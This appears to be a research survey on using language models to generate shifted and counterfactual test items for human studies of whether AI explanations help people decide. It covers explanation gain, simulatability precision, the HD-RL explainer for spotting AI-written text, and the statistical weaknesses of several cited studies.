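# Using language models to generate new test items for human studies of AI explanations

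## What a transfer test of explanations measures

Many AI systems explain their advice to people with a few sentences, some highlighted words, or a list of things to check. Researchers usually test these explanations by giving people cases to decide, which tend to come from the same collection as the cases used to build the system. A transfer test instead uses altered versions of old cases, or cases from another field, and measures whether the explanations still help people decide correctly. Language models can now write such cases in large numbers, which makes transfer tests much easier to set up but also introduces new ways to get them wrong.

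Even on familiar cases, it is hard to show that explanations help people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. When a method does seem to raise people's accuracy, the next question is how far the benefit extends to unfamiliar cases.

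### A trained explainer for spotting AI-written text

In October 2026, Shu, Guo and colleagues published one such method in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to help people tell whether a person or a language model had written a short social-media post. An *item* is a post together with the question and its two possible answers. Its *key* is the answer that counts as correct, here the post's real origin. The *recipients* are the people who read an explanation and then decide, and the *explainer* is the AI system that produces the explanations, here a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.6.

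The explanations are short lists of hints. Each hint begins with "Look for" and names a feature of the text, sometimes with an example. None of the hints includes a verdict. Shu and colleagues worried that readers who saw a verdict would anchor on it and stop examining the text.

The human half of the items consists of 2,260 Reddit posts of between 50 and 250 words, all from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For the other half, GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary. GPT-5.4, with the prompts for these two steps, is the *item generator*. Of the 4,520 texts, 60% were used to collect human decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final test. Each Reddit post stayed in the same group as the post generated from it.

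The training method, HD-RL, requires an estimate of how people would react to every explanation the model tries. Asking people each time would take far too long, so it uses a simulator. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether texts were written by AI, covering 2,712 texts, with hints from three commercial models. They were right 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance, and only 41.2% of the time on AI-written texts. The researchers built the simulator by training five small neural networks on these decisions to predict how likely a reader is to answer "AI", using Qwen's internal representation of a text and its hints. The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on texts outside its training data. Without information about the individual reader, any predictor could reach at most about 73%. The simulator's accuracy fell to 60.8% without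 the hints as input, so its predictions depend on the explanation as well as the text.

In the last stage, Qwen writes eight explanations for each text. For each explanation, the simulator estimates the probability *q* that a reader would choose the right answer, and the reward is 1 + log *q*, with a floor of −5. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring explanations more likely. Because of the logarithm, an explanation that would lead most readers to the wrong answer gets a much lower reward, while improving an already good explanation raises its reward only slightly.

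In the final experiment, 693 participants made 7,455 decisions on 678 texts. Each participant was randomly assigned to see explanations from one of four explainers, all of which started from the same Qwen model. The percentages below are estimates adjusted for differences between texts and between participants.

| Training method | What the training rewarded | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
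|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | Correct choice by simulated people | 63.7 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| LLM decision | The same, with a simulator fitted to a language model's choices | 55.1 | 61.8 | 48.2 |
| VR-GRPO | Correct verdict by the explainer itself | 54.6 | 61.0 | 48.1 |
| DPO-RLAIF | Preference of a language-model judge | 51.0 | 57.6 | 44.3 |

HD-RL leads by more than eight points, mostly because of the AI-written texts, and the wording of the hints may explain this. A hint about informal, emotive language implies a human author, and one about neatly balanced contrasts implies a machine. In the first round of data collection, recipients judged AI-written texts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints leaned towards "AI" and 37.3% when they leaned towards "human". That comparison was not randomised, as Shu and colleagues point out, but it suggests that recipients may mostly follow the lean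 of the hints. The explainer gets only the text, so its hints can lean the right way only if it detects the signs of authorship itself. If recipients do mostly follow the hints, HD-RL's benefit on new kinds of text would depend on whether Qwen can still detect those signs, and recipients may have learned rather little about AI writing.

### The missing baseline and the missing shift

The 63.7% is accuracy *with* explanations. The *explanation gain* is recipients' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it, on the same items. This gain is unknown because no group in the experiment judged the texts without explanations. The 51.3% from the first round cannot be used as the accuracy without explanations, because those volunteers also saw hints, which may have misled them.

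Other experiments give only a rough idea of the baseline. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), four people with little experience of language models judged 60 articles unaided and were right about 52% of the time. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), lists several studies with results near chance, but also one in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. HD-RL's explanations would improve accuracy by about twelve percentage points if the first group's accuracy is the baseline, but by only about three if the lecturers' is. None of these people judged the Reddit posts, so either figure could be off.

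The test texts were new to the explainer, but they came from the same collection of forum posts and the same GPT-5.4 rewriting pipeline as the training texts. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to sound like a regular Reddit user and to avoid emojis, bullet points, words in groups of three and too many em dashes. These instructions produce one style of AI writing, and HD-RL may have specialised in it. Testing this requires *shifted items*, which differ in a stated way from the items the researchers used to develop the explanations.

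The quantity of interest is then the change in explanation gain: the gain on shifted items minus the gain on original items. With A₁ for accuracy with explanations and A₀ for accuracy without them,

change in gain = [A₁(shifted) − A₀(shifted)] − [A₁(original) − A₀(original)].

All four accuracies are necessary. Suppose people with explanations score 64% on the original items and 58% on the shifted ones. If people without explanations score 54% and 48%, the gain is ten points on both sets, so the explanations have transferred and the new items are just harder. If people without explanations instead score 54% and 56%, the gain shrinks from ten points to two.

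Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on HD-RL, define the same difference more generally and call it the behavioral value of explanation. Their definition allows decisions to be scored by any measure of usefulness. It requires both groups to see the same information, including any AI prediction, except for the explanation. Experimenters can easily break this condition by comparing people who get a prediction and an explanation with people who get neither.

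In a reanalysis of two earlier experiments with human participants, the gains in accuracy from explanations varied widely by task. When people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, highlighted words raised accuracy by ten points and similar examples by eight. When they judged whether a product review was positive, the change ranged from minus two points to plus one, because people already did well alone. Highlighting randomly chosen words in the hotel reviews still raised accuracy by seven points. So a positive gain is weak evidence that the *content* of an explanation helped, and it is sensible to add a comparison with sham explanations.

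Reliance on the AI also cannot replace accuracy as the outcome. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made participants follow the AI's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. A small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) isolated the effect of the explanation by showing 27 participants the prediction first. When the explanation was added, their accuracy stayed at about 34% where the prediction was wrong and went from 65% to 62% where it was right.

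### A shifted set for the detection task

Research on automatic detectors involves no human participants, but its test designs could serve as a plan for the items HD-RL lacks. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) separates shifts to a new prompt, a new generating model and a new dataset. *MELD* (2026) tests a detector on text from four generators not used in its training. All four start from the same 7,862 human texts, which gives 31,448 AI texts in genres from news to poetry. Each AI text is then altered in six ways, such as swapping synonyms, changing spacing or substituting look-alike characters.

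For HD-RL, one block of items could keep the Reddit topics and replace GPT-5.4 with another model. A second could keep GPT-5.4 but use news articles or recipes, with human texts of the same genre from before ChatGPT. A third could paraphrase the AI posts. If each block changes only one thing, a drop in the gain can be traced to that change. The paraphrased block needs care. *MELD* uses separate training labels for polished, paraphrased and fully generated texts, and a human post that a model has polished has no obvious correct answer in a test with only two options.

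Russell and colleagues ran a similar test with people. Five annotators who often use language models for writing judged five batches of 60 articles. Half of each batch was written by humans and half by AI, with a different AI source for each batch: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to avoid the known signs of AI writing. The annotators' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. But one annotator, who caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, caught 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those by o1-pro with the instructions. This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. A rule of thumb can work for several generators and fail on the next, and an explanation that teaches the rule would fail too.

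### Right about the world or right about the model

The detection task is a *correctness test*, in which recipients must find the right answer about the world. In a *simulation test*, they must predict what the AI system will answer, whether or not the answer is right. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) used a simulation test to see whether people's understanding of an AI carries over from one domain to another. Participants learned how much weight an AI gives to factors such as body mass index when it estimates the risk of heart disease, and then had to work out its estimates for diabetes. A companion experiment tested transfer between two kinds of air pollution. Explanations that presented the second set of weights as a modification of the first helped more than explanations of only one domain or of each domain separately, but they also required more mental effort.

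In a simulation test, the researcher gets the answer key by running the model on each item and recording its output, even when that output is wrong. This works for any item the model can take as input, including invented patients, so simulation tests are easy to extend with generated material. A recipient can also get a perfect score while sharing every error the model makes.

A correctness key is a claim about the world, and somebody has to know that it is true. Authorship suits generated items unusually well because Shu and colleagues know where each of their texts came from. Reoffending does not suit them, because an invented defendant has no actual outcome, so even a realistic generated profile has no correctness key. Items for which a language model supplies both the case and the answer fall between these extremes. If the model's answer is wrong, recipients who answer correctly lose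 marks.

### Explanations at hand and explanations remembered

Researchers can use shifted items in two different experiments. In the first, the explainer writes a new explanation for every shifted item, and recipients read it before they decide. This measures the explainer and the recipient together. The gain from explanations can disappear because the model explains unfamiliar cases badly or because people no longer know how to use its explanations. In the second, recipients see explanations only on the original items and then answer the shifted items without them, so any benefit must come from what they carry over from the original items.

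The formula for the gain works for both, but in a carry-over test "without the explanation" refers to people who practised earlier without explanations. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out such a design for fact-checking. The later test has to come after a delay, without AI help, and use new claims, since otherwise it may measure memory for old ones. Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that gets no extra practice. AI users may well do better than the group with no extra practice but worse than the group that practises without AI. In that case, the AI has taught them something, but less than practising alone would have.

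Experiments with people give little reason to assume that gains made with AI help last once the help is removed. Trattner reviews a study of high-school mathematics in which students with unrestricted AI help did better during practice but worse afterwards than students who never had it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI assistance clearly improved play in a game scored in discs. After the assistance was removed, the assisted group held on average 0.25 discs more than the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. The form of the explanation may matter. Trattner also cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which people did better on their own after contrastive explanations than after one-sided ones.

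Feedback complicates such tests because it can improve performance by itself. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, had 254 Czech speakers pick the human-written text from pairs in which GPT-4o had written the other. Those told after each trial whether they were right improved significantly without any explanations. The site where Shu and colleagues collected their 21,263 decisions also showed the correct answer after each response. A carry-over test on this task would have to give both groups the same items and the same feedback. Otherwise, improvement from feedback could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

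### Shifted cases from existing data

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports an early experiment that tested people on shifted cases, taken from existing datasets rather than generated. Liu, Lai and Tan split each dataset by one attribute, trained a simple AI model on one part, and drew test cases from both that part (original cases) and the other (shifted cases). In the ICPSR task, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in BIOS, they guessed a person's profession from a short online biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, and each participant decided ten original and ten shifted cases.

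| Task | Shifted cases | People alone, original → shifted | AI alone, original → shifted | Effect of AI assistance on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Defendants under 25 | 60.9% → 55.9% | 68.4% → 55.0% | None detected on either set |
| COMPAS | Defendants under 26 | 60.0% → 54.5% | 65.5% → 56.1% | None detected on either set |
| BIOS | Biographies under 281 characters | 63.5% → 68.4% | 84.1% → 76.6% | Higher on both sets when present during the test |

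The column for people alone shows why a test also needs a group that judges the shifted items without explanations. Young defendants were harder for unaided participants to judge, while short biographies were if anything easier. Assisted accuracy alone would have made these differences in difficulty look like failures or successes of transfer.

The six conditions also separated the effect of having assistance during the test from the effect of having seen explanations earlier. Some participants saw explanations only in the training phase, others saw them in both phases, and a control group saw none. Performance in BIOS improved only when assistance was present during the test, so there was no sign of carry-over from training. This improvement is not an explanation gain either, because the assistance combined the AI's predicted answer with highlighted words, and no group saw the prediction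 alone. Liu and colleagues also report an "accuracy gain", defined as the accuracy of assisted people minus the accuracy of the AI. It was less negative on shifted cases in all three tasks, largely because the AI got worse. People were also less likely to follow the AI's mistakes on shifted cases in ICPSR and in some conditions of COMPAS, but not in BIOS.

### Why researchers generate the items

Researchers who create a shift by splitting a dataset can use only the differences the data already contain. Liu and colleagues considered a split by gender but dropped it because the AI's accuracy hardly changed. Prior arrests were unsuitable because too many defendants had the same value. That left age, but younger defendants probably differ from older ones in other ways too, such as the length of their records. With generated items, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. To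 keep the topic fixed, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond when an AI declines to answer, used models to produce true and false answers to the same questions instead of collecting natural errors. Russell and colleagues likewise gave each AI article the same title and subtitle as its human counterpart.

Another reason to use new items is that they are new to both the language model and the participants, at least until someone publishes them. COMPAS became famous through press coverage in 2016, so a language model that explains its cases today has quite possibly been trained on them. Participants may also know widely used items.

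Generating test items with language models saves money on writing, but human judgments remain expensive. Once *MELD*'s pipeline existed, adding four more generators produced tens of thousands more texts with no further human writing. Russell and colleagues paid nine annotators $2 per judgment and about $4,900 in all.

A search in early December 2026 found no study that combines generated shifted items, a correctness key, and human recipients who decide with and without explanations. Russell and colleagues come closest, with generated shifts, human judges and known authorship, but their annotators wrote explanations rather than received them. Liu and colleagues showed people explanations on shifted cases with true outcomes, but all the cases came from existing records. Wang and colleagues tested transfer to a new domain, but used the model's answers as the key. HD-RL uses generated items,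 a sound key and hundreds of recipients, and its data and code are public, so a group without hints and a second item generator would be fairly modest additions.

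## Generating variants of a case that has been explained

The simplest way to get a shifted item is to change part of a case that the AI system has already explained. The result is a *counterfactual variant*, or variant for short. Someone who has understood from the explanation how the system decides should be able to predict its answer to the variant. Almost all research on variants therefore uses simulation tests, in which researchers get the key by running the model on the variant. Researchers who want a correctness test can write variants in the same ways, but they usually have to get the keys from another source.

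### Questions written to fit an explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of prompting a language model for variants that fit a particular explanation, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Earlier researchers had tested written explanations by asking people to predict the model's answer to the same question it had just explained. That is a poor test because the explanation may contain the answer. Chen and colleagues instead asked for predictions on new questions.

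Most of the starting questions come from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning. One is "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Casablanca is in Morocco, that people in this Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.

A language model then receives the question, the answer and the explanation. It writes a follow-up question whose answer it can confidently guess from these, and adds its guess. Some of the worked examples in the prompt start from false explanations. In one, a model has explained that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. The follow-up question asks whether pigs can use them, and the expected answer is yes. The generator thus learns to follow an explanation even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues generated ten variants for each StrategyQA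 explanation. For the BLT example, one variant was "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?"

Three paid annotators then read each variant together with the original question, answer and explanation. They had to infer the model's answer to the variant or decide that the explanation did not determine it, in which case the variant was dropped. They had to follow the explanation wherever it applied, even where it was wrong, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps.

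It can be hard to decide whether an explanation lets a reader infer the model's answer to a new question. For example, annotators saw an explanation that compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans, followed by the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought a reader could infer the model's answer, because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. To reduce such disputes, Chen and colleagues defined the task as one of logical implication and admitted only annotators who got at least nine of eleven questions right in an entry exam. Agreement on StrategyQA was still only moderate.

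Finally, the model answers the variants. Readers of the BLT explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer yes to the pork belly question, but it answered no. Its explanation was factually sound but gave people the wrong idea of how it would behave.

Chen and colleagues compute two scores from this. Let C* be the set of usable variants of a case, h(x′) the answer a reader infers for the variant x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Then

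precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where the sum runs over the usable variants and 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If six of ten variants are usable and readers infer the model's answer correctly on five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other score is

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different variants in C*,

where α measures how similar two questions are. One of the three measures they tried, Jaccard similarity, ignores very common words and divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in both. Suppose a second variant asks about pepperoni instead of pork belly. The two questions then share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.5. An explanation scores high on generality if it settles many different questions. The score also depends on the item generator,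 since a generator that writes ten near-copies of one question will make any explanation look narrow.

| Item generator | Usable variants | Diversity (generality with Jaccard similarity, × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 61.0 |
| GPT-4 | 56.1% | 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mixed | 58.7% | 66.2 |
| Polyjuice | 55.9% | 33.6 |

More than four in ten variants from every generator were unusable. Polyjuice's share of usable variants was about the same as the newer models', although it is an older tool, based on the language model GPT-2, that rewords a question without looking at the explanation. The benefit of prompting a large model was variety. GPT-3.5's variants were 68% more diverse than Polyjuice's, averaged over the three similarity measures, and mixing the two GPT models added another 12%. The mixed set also had the highest usable share, but probably not because of the mixing, since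 simply pooling two sets would normally give a share between those of the two.

To check the procedure, Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had rejected. They used only questions that it had originally answered correctly, so it was always justifying a false answer. Precision fell from 83.4% for normal explanations to 38.2% for the forced ones. On yes/no questions that is worse than guessing, so the forced explanations led people to expect the opposite of the model's later answer more often than not. GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's, but there was no clear difference between reasoning written before the answer (a *chain of thought*) and a justification written afterwards. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), so asking readers whether they find an explanation convincing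 cannot replace the test.

Precision does not measure explanation gain, however, because nobody predicted the answers without the explanations. A reader who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer to each variant might do quite well, since the models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. Precision is also hard to compare across explainers. The item generator takes the explanation as input, so each explanation gets its own set of variants, and an explainer that scores higher may have better explanations or just easier questions. To compare explainers, researchers should pool the variants and test every explainer on all of them, or generate the variants without using any explanation.

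### Controlled edits

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline and asked how much the result depends on the kind of variant. They used seven variants of each StrategyQA question. Three came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, with nearly the same prompt as in Chen and colleagues' study. Unlike in that study, the models were given only the original question and the yes/no answer, so they could not tailor the variants to an explanation.

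The other four were controlled edits, each of which changes one known aspect of the question:

- **Synonym:** a lexical database supplies a synonym or a broader term for the key word. The example in the paper turns "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car, which is in fact a narrower term and a faster vehicle.
- **Quantifier:** a word moves up or down a hand-made scale, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
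- **Added context:** one or two supporting facts from the dataset go into the question.
- **Flipped presupposition:** GPT-4 adds an if-clause that should reverse the answer. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The variant asks the same about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

Only the last edit needs a language model.

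The human study had 28 volunteers, all students and most of them frequent users of language models. It used 50 original questions, each with seven variants, and explanations from GPT-4. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a variant. They rated their confidence that they could predict GPT-4's answer to the variant, guessed whether it would be yes or no, and wrote down why. In the second phase, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer added.

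| Variant | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Variants on which the model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 53% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 52% |
| Flipped presupposition | 36% | 40% | +4 | 53% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 | 35% |
| Synonym | 76% | 80% | +4 | 40% |
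| Quantifier | 82% | 84% | +2 | 40% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 | |

The last column covers all the variants, not just those in the human study. The seven accuracies with explanations average 63.6% rather than the printed 63.4%, but the difference is too small to matter.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve the predictions of both people and language models. For people, the numbers are too small to support this. Each row rests on 100 questions. For added context, the largest gain, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 100 is

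√(0.76 × 0.24 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +17 points. The intervals for the other edits are about as wide, and all of them include zero.

This calculation is a little too strict, because participants saw the same questions in both phases. In a paired comparison, only the answers that change count. A gain of six points means that six more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If no answer got worse, a sign test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03, which would just pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But if seven answers improved and one got worse, p is 0.07. The gains of four and two points cannot pass even if no answer got worse, since p would be 0.125 for four points and higher for two. Hong and Roth also describe participants whose correct first guess turned wrong after they read a persuasive explanation, so it would be surprising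 if there were no such cases among the variants with added context. With seven types of variant, a single p-value of 0.03 would also be weak evidence.

The overall gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. It would be significant only if fewer than about 60 answers changed between the phases, and the paper does not give that number. The 700 answers are also not independent, because they come from 28 people and 50 original questions. The study therefore does not show whether GPT-4's explanations helped people a little or not at all.

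Confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of this increase may come from seeing the questions a second time, since the phase without explanations always came first and no group repeated the task without them. If the explanations were responsible, they made people much more certain but hardly more accurate, which is a problem for anyone who relies on an AI system.

The differences in difficulty between variants are far larger than the gains. Unaided accuracy ranges from 36% to 82%, partly because many participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to the variant as to the original question. That assumption holds for 60 to 65% of the variants with a synonym, a new quantifier or added context, but only for about half of the others (the last column of the table shows how often it fails). When a variant is little more than a paraphrase, people are right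 without help, so an explanation adds nothing. People do need help with flipped presuppositions, but the explanation often does not mention the condition that the variant changes. A test should therefore contain known proportions of variants that change the model's answer and variants that do not, because otherwise a finding of no gain may reflect the choice of edits.

Hong and Roth also ran the test with two language models in place of the participants, and the models gained much more than people did, between 15 and 31 points on average. Most of that gain seems to come from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, whereas people always had to choose. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to variants GPT-4 had written, chain-of-thought explanations raised its accuracy from 66% to 81%. The explanations mainly made it more willing to answer, since its accuracy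 on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%.

### Neighbours from real records

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, prefer not to use synthetic variants, for three reasons. First, many methods change only one feature at a time, so they cannot test whether an explanation captures how features work together. Second, random word insertions and unconstrained edits by a language model often produce irrelevant or impossible cases. Third, if a variant differs too much from the original, it tests the model's knowledge of the world more than its stated reasoning.

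They illustrate the objection about knowledge with a worked example from Chen and colleagues' prompt. A model has compared the weights of a hummingbird (2 grams) and a pea (1 gram), and the variant question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. Readers can apply the same comparison, but they also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

In their clearest example of an incoherent variant, the original patient has breast cancer, is between 60 and 69 years old, and went through menopause at 40 or later. The variant changes her age to between 30 and 39 but still says she went through menopause at 40 or later. No such patient can exist, so it is hard to see what a correct prediction about her would prove. The variant comes from a method by Matton and colleagues (2025), which identifies the concepts in a question and changes them one by one. The example is evidence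 against changing features in isolation. It is weaker evidence against free prompting, which Chen and colleagues use, because there the generator can adjust the rest of the case to fit.

Mayne and colleagues instead look for variants among existing records. They use seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who leave, income, bank marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the six tabular datasets, they group numerical values such as age into ranges and turn each record into a short description. A record's variants are other records that differ from it in at most two features. A record can be a starting case only if it has at least ten variants with a reasonable balance of real outcomes. They sample 1,000 pairs of an original and a variant from each dataset, for a total of 7,000.

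They also rescale the explanation gain. With accuracies A₁ (with explanations) and A₀ (without),

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that comes from the explanations. For GPT-5.2, predictions improved from 72.5% to 82.05% correct. That is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7%.

Explanations helped to predict all 18 models in the study. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11% to 36.5% when normalised. The predictions came from five language models rather than from people, and the figures are averages over the five.

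All five predictors were wrong on about 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, even though they had the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Normalising helps compare tests with different baselines, but it can make noise look like a large effect. In Hong and Roth's human study, the six points for added context become a normalised gain of 25%, because people had only 24 points left to gain. The four points for flipped presuppositions become about 6%. Neither gain can be distinguished from chance. The formula also assumes perfect prediction is possible, but language models do not always give the same answer twice. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer repeatedly and calculated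 that an ideal predictor, which always names the more frequent answer, would have a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B.

The results also depend on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker ones, because the stronger ones already predicted better without explanations. These results don't show how much explanations would help people.

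A positive gain also doesn't show that an explanation reveals how this particular model decides. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. Self-explanations have a small but statistically reliable advantage, and most of the benefit comes from reading any sensible argument for the answer. A human study could include the same swap as a stricter version of the sham explanations in the previous section.

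### What real neighbours can and cannot reach

Real records are especially useful for correctness tests because most of them come with a real outcome. The heart-disease data record whether each patient had the disease, so a variant taken from these data has an answer key that no model had to supply. An edited patient may not keep the original outcome. Real outcomes can also differ widely from the answer keys of a simulation test. Across the datasets with known outcomes, the 18 models matched the real outcome only about 58% of the time.

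Drawing test cases from existing data limits what a researcher can ask. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations will still help with a new treatment, or with a group of patients it has never seen, will not find those cases in its records. The selection rules also require a starting case to have at least ten close neighbours, which excludes many of the unusual people for whom a transfer test would be most interesting.

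The limit of two changed features also keeps the test cases close to the original. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five changes for one of their models, the normalised gain fell steadily with distance. They see this as natural, because an explanation describes how a model behaves around one case. A transfer test is meant to measure that decline, but a set of such close variants would capture little of it.

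A combination that is absent from the data may also still be possible. Another of the paper's examples of an incoherent variant is an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month. No one in the employee data fits this description, but the founder of a struggling company might well do so. A test of transfer needs unusual cases like this one, as distinct from contradictions such as a woman in her thirties who had her menopause after 40. The employee data are also synthetic, and a program generated the self-driving dilemmas, so only five of the seven datasets consist of records collected from the real world.

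It therefore makes sense to use real neighbours for small shifts and generated variants for larger ones, with a check for contradictions. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they moved from tables to text. They had a language model apply Matton and colleagues' method to a set of questions about social bias, with an added instruction that the variants had to be possible. The resulting 2,013 pairs gave normalised gains of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, again with language models as predictors. These gains are much lower than on most of the tables, though close to the 6% on the driving dilemmas. The lower gains may come from the subject or from the way the variants were made, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

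For some texts, people have already written suitable variants. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a reading-comprehension dataset with several questions about each Wikipedia passage. One question serves as the original and another, drawn at random from the same passage, as the variant, which gives 1,204 pairs without generating new questions. With GPT-5-mini as the predictor, chain-of-thought explanations raised the share of exactly predicted answers by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and naming the most influential word made almost no difference. With random pairs, however, nobody controls how the two questions relate. In one published example of a successful prediction, the explanation already states that the passage does not mention the office that the second question asks about, so the predictor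 only had to find the answer there, much as in older tests that used the explained question itself.

### Variants for open-ended answers

A yes/no answer is easy to compare with a prediction, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice, however good the explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore break explanations into small units of information. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, and the new article is about the opening of the Paris Olympics, readers can at least expect the summary to mention the opening ceremony.

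GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs and explanations, generated three variants per explanation, and listed the units in each explanation. Student annotators then checked which units appeared in the variant and which appeared in the model's new output. A news variant was usable only if it contained every unit of the explanation, and precision was the share of those units that appeared in the new output. For medical advice, the variant had to contain all the units describing the patient, and precision was the share of suggestions that appeared in the new output.

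| Task | Usable variants | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 74 of 76 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | 52 of 90 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gap partly reflects the instructions. The news prompt required GPT-4 Turbo to keep its explanations abstract and not reveal the article's topic or any details. An explanation such as "Include the key event" applies to nearly every news story, so almost any variant is usable. A medical explanation refers to particular symptoms, and the variant has to include all of them while still being a different case. Even then, one new detail can rightly change the advice, as in Limpijankit and colleagues' example of someone with chest pain during exercise who mentions a new high-caffeine supplement. The medical scores are also less trustworthy, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical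 explanations into units correctly, compared with 96% for news.

The annotators scored the outputs by comparing lists with texts and never guessed what the model would write, so the study did not test human prediction. It also lacked a baseline, which is a serious gap for news. Almost every competent summary mentions the key event, so a precision of 0.8 or 0.9 may reflect what summaries usually contain more than the quality of the explanations. A fairer test would show people several candidate outputs, only one of them from the model, and count how often they pick the right one with and without the explanation. Chen and colleagues had already suggested such a format in 2023.

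Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, turn open-ended behaviour back into a yes/no question. Their system, CHIVE, mostly draws on real conversations with chatbots. A language model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and looks for something unexpected. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one conversation, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. After the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. The test question is whether this edit would change the behaviour, and the correct answer is yes.

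Each key is based on many responses, so one odd answer cannot decide it. An edit counts as a "yes" if it shifts the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as a "no" if it shifts it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard edits that fall in between. The "no" items are not obvious, because the agent had selected each of these edits as promising. Language-model judges also remove edits that change several things at once and behaviours that vary with any small rewording, such as whether a story's heroine is called Sarah or Anna. A full investigation costs one or two dollars and yields up to four items.

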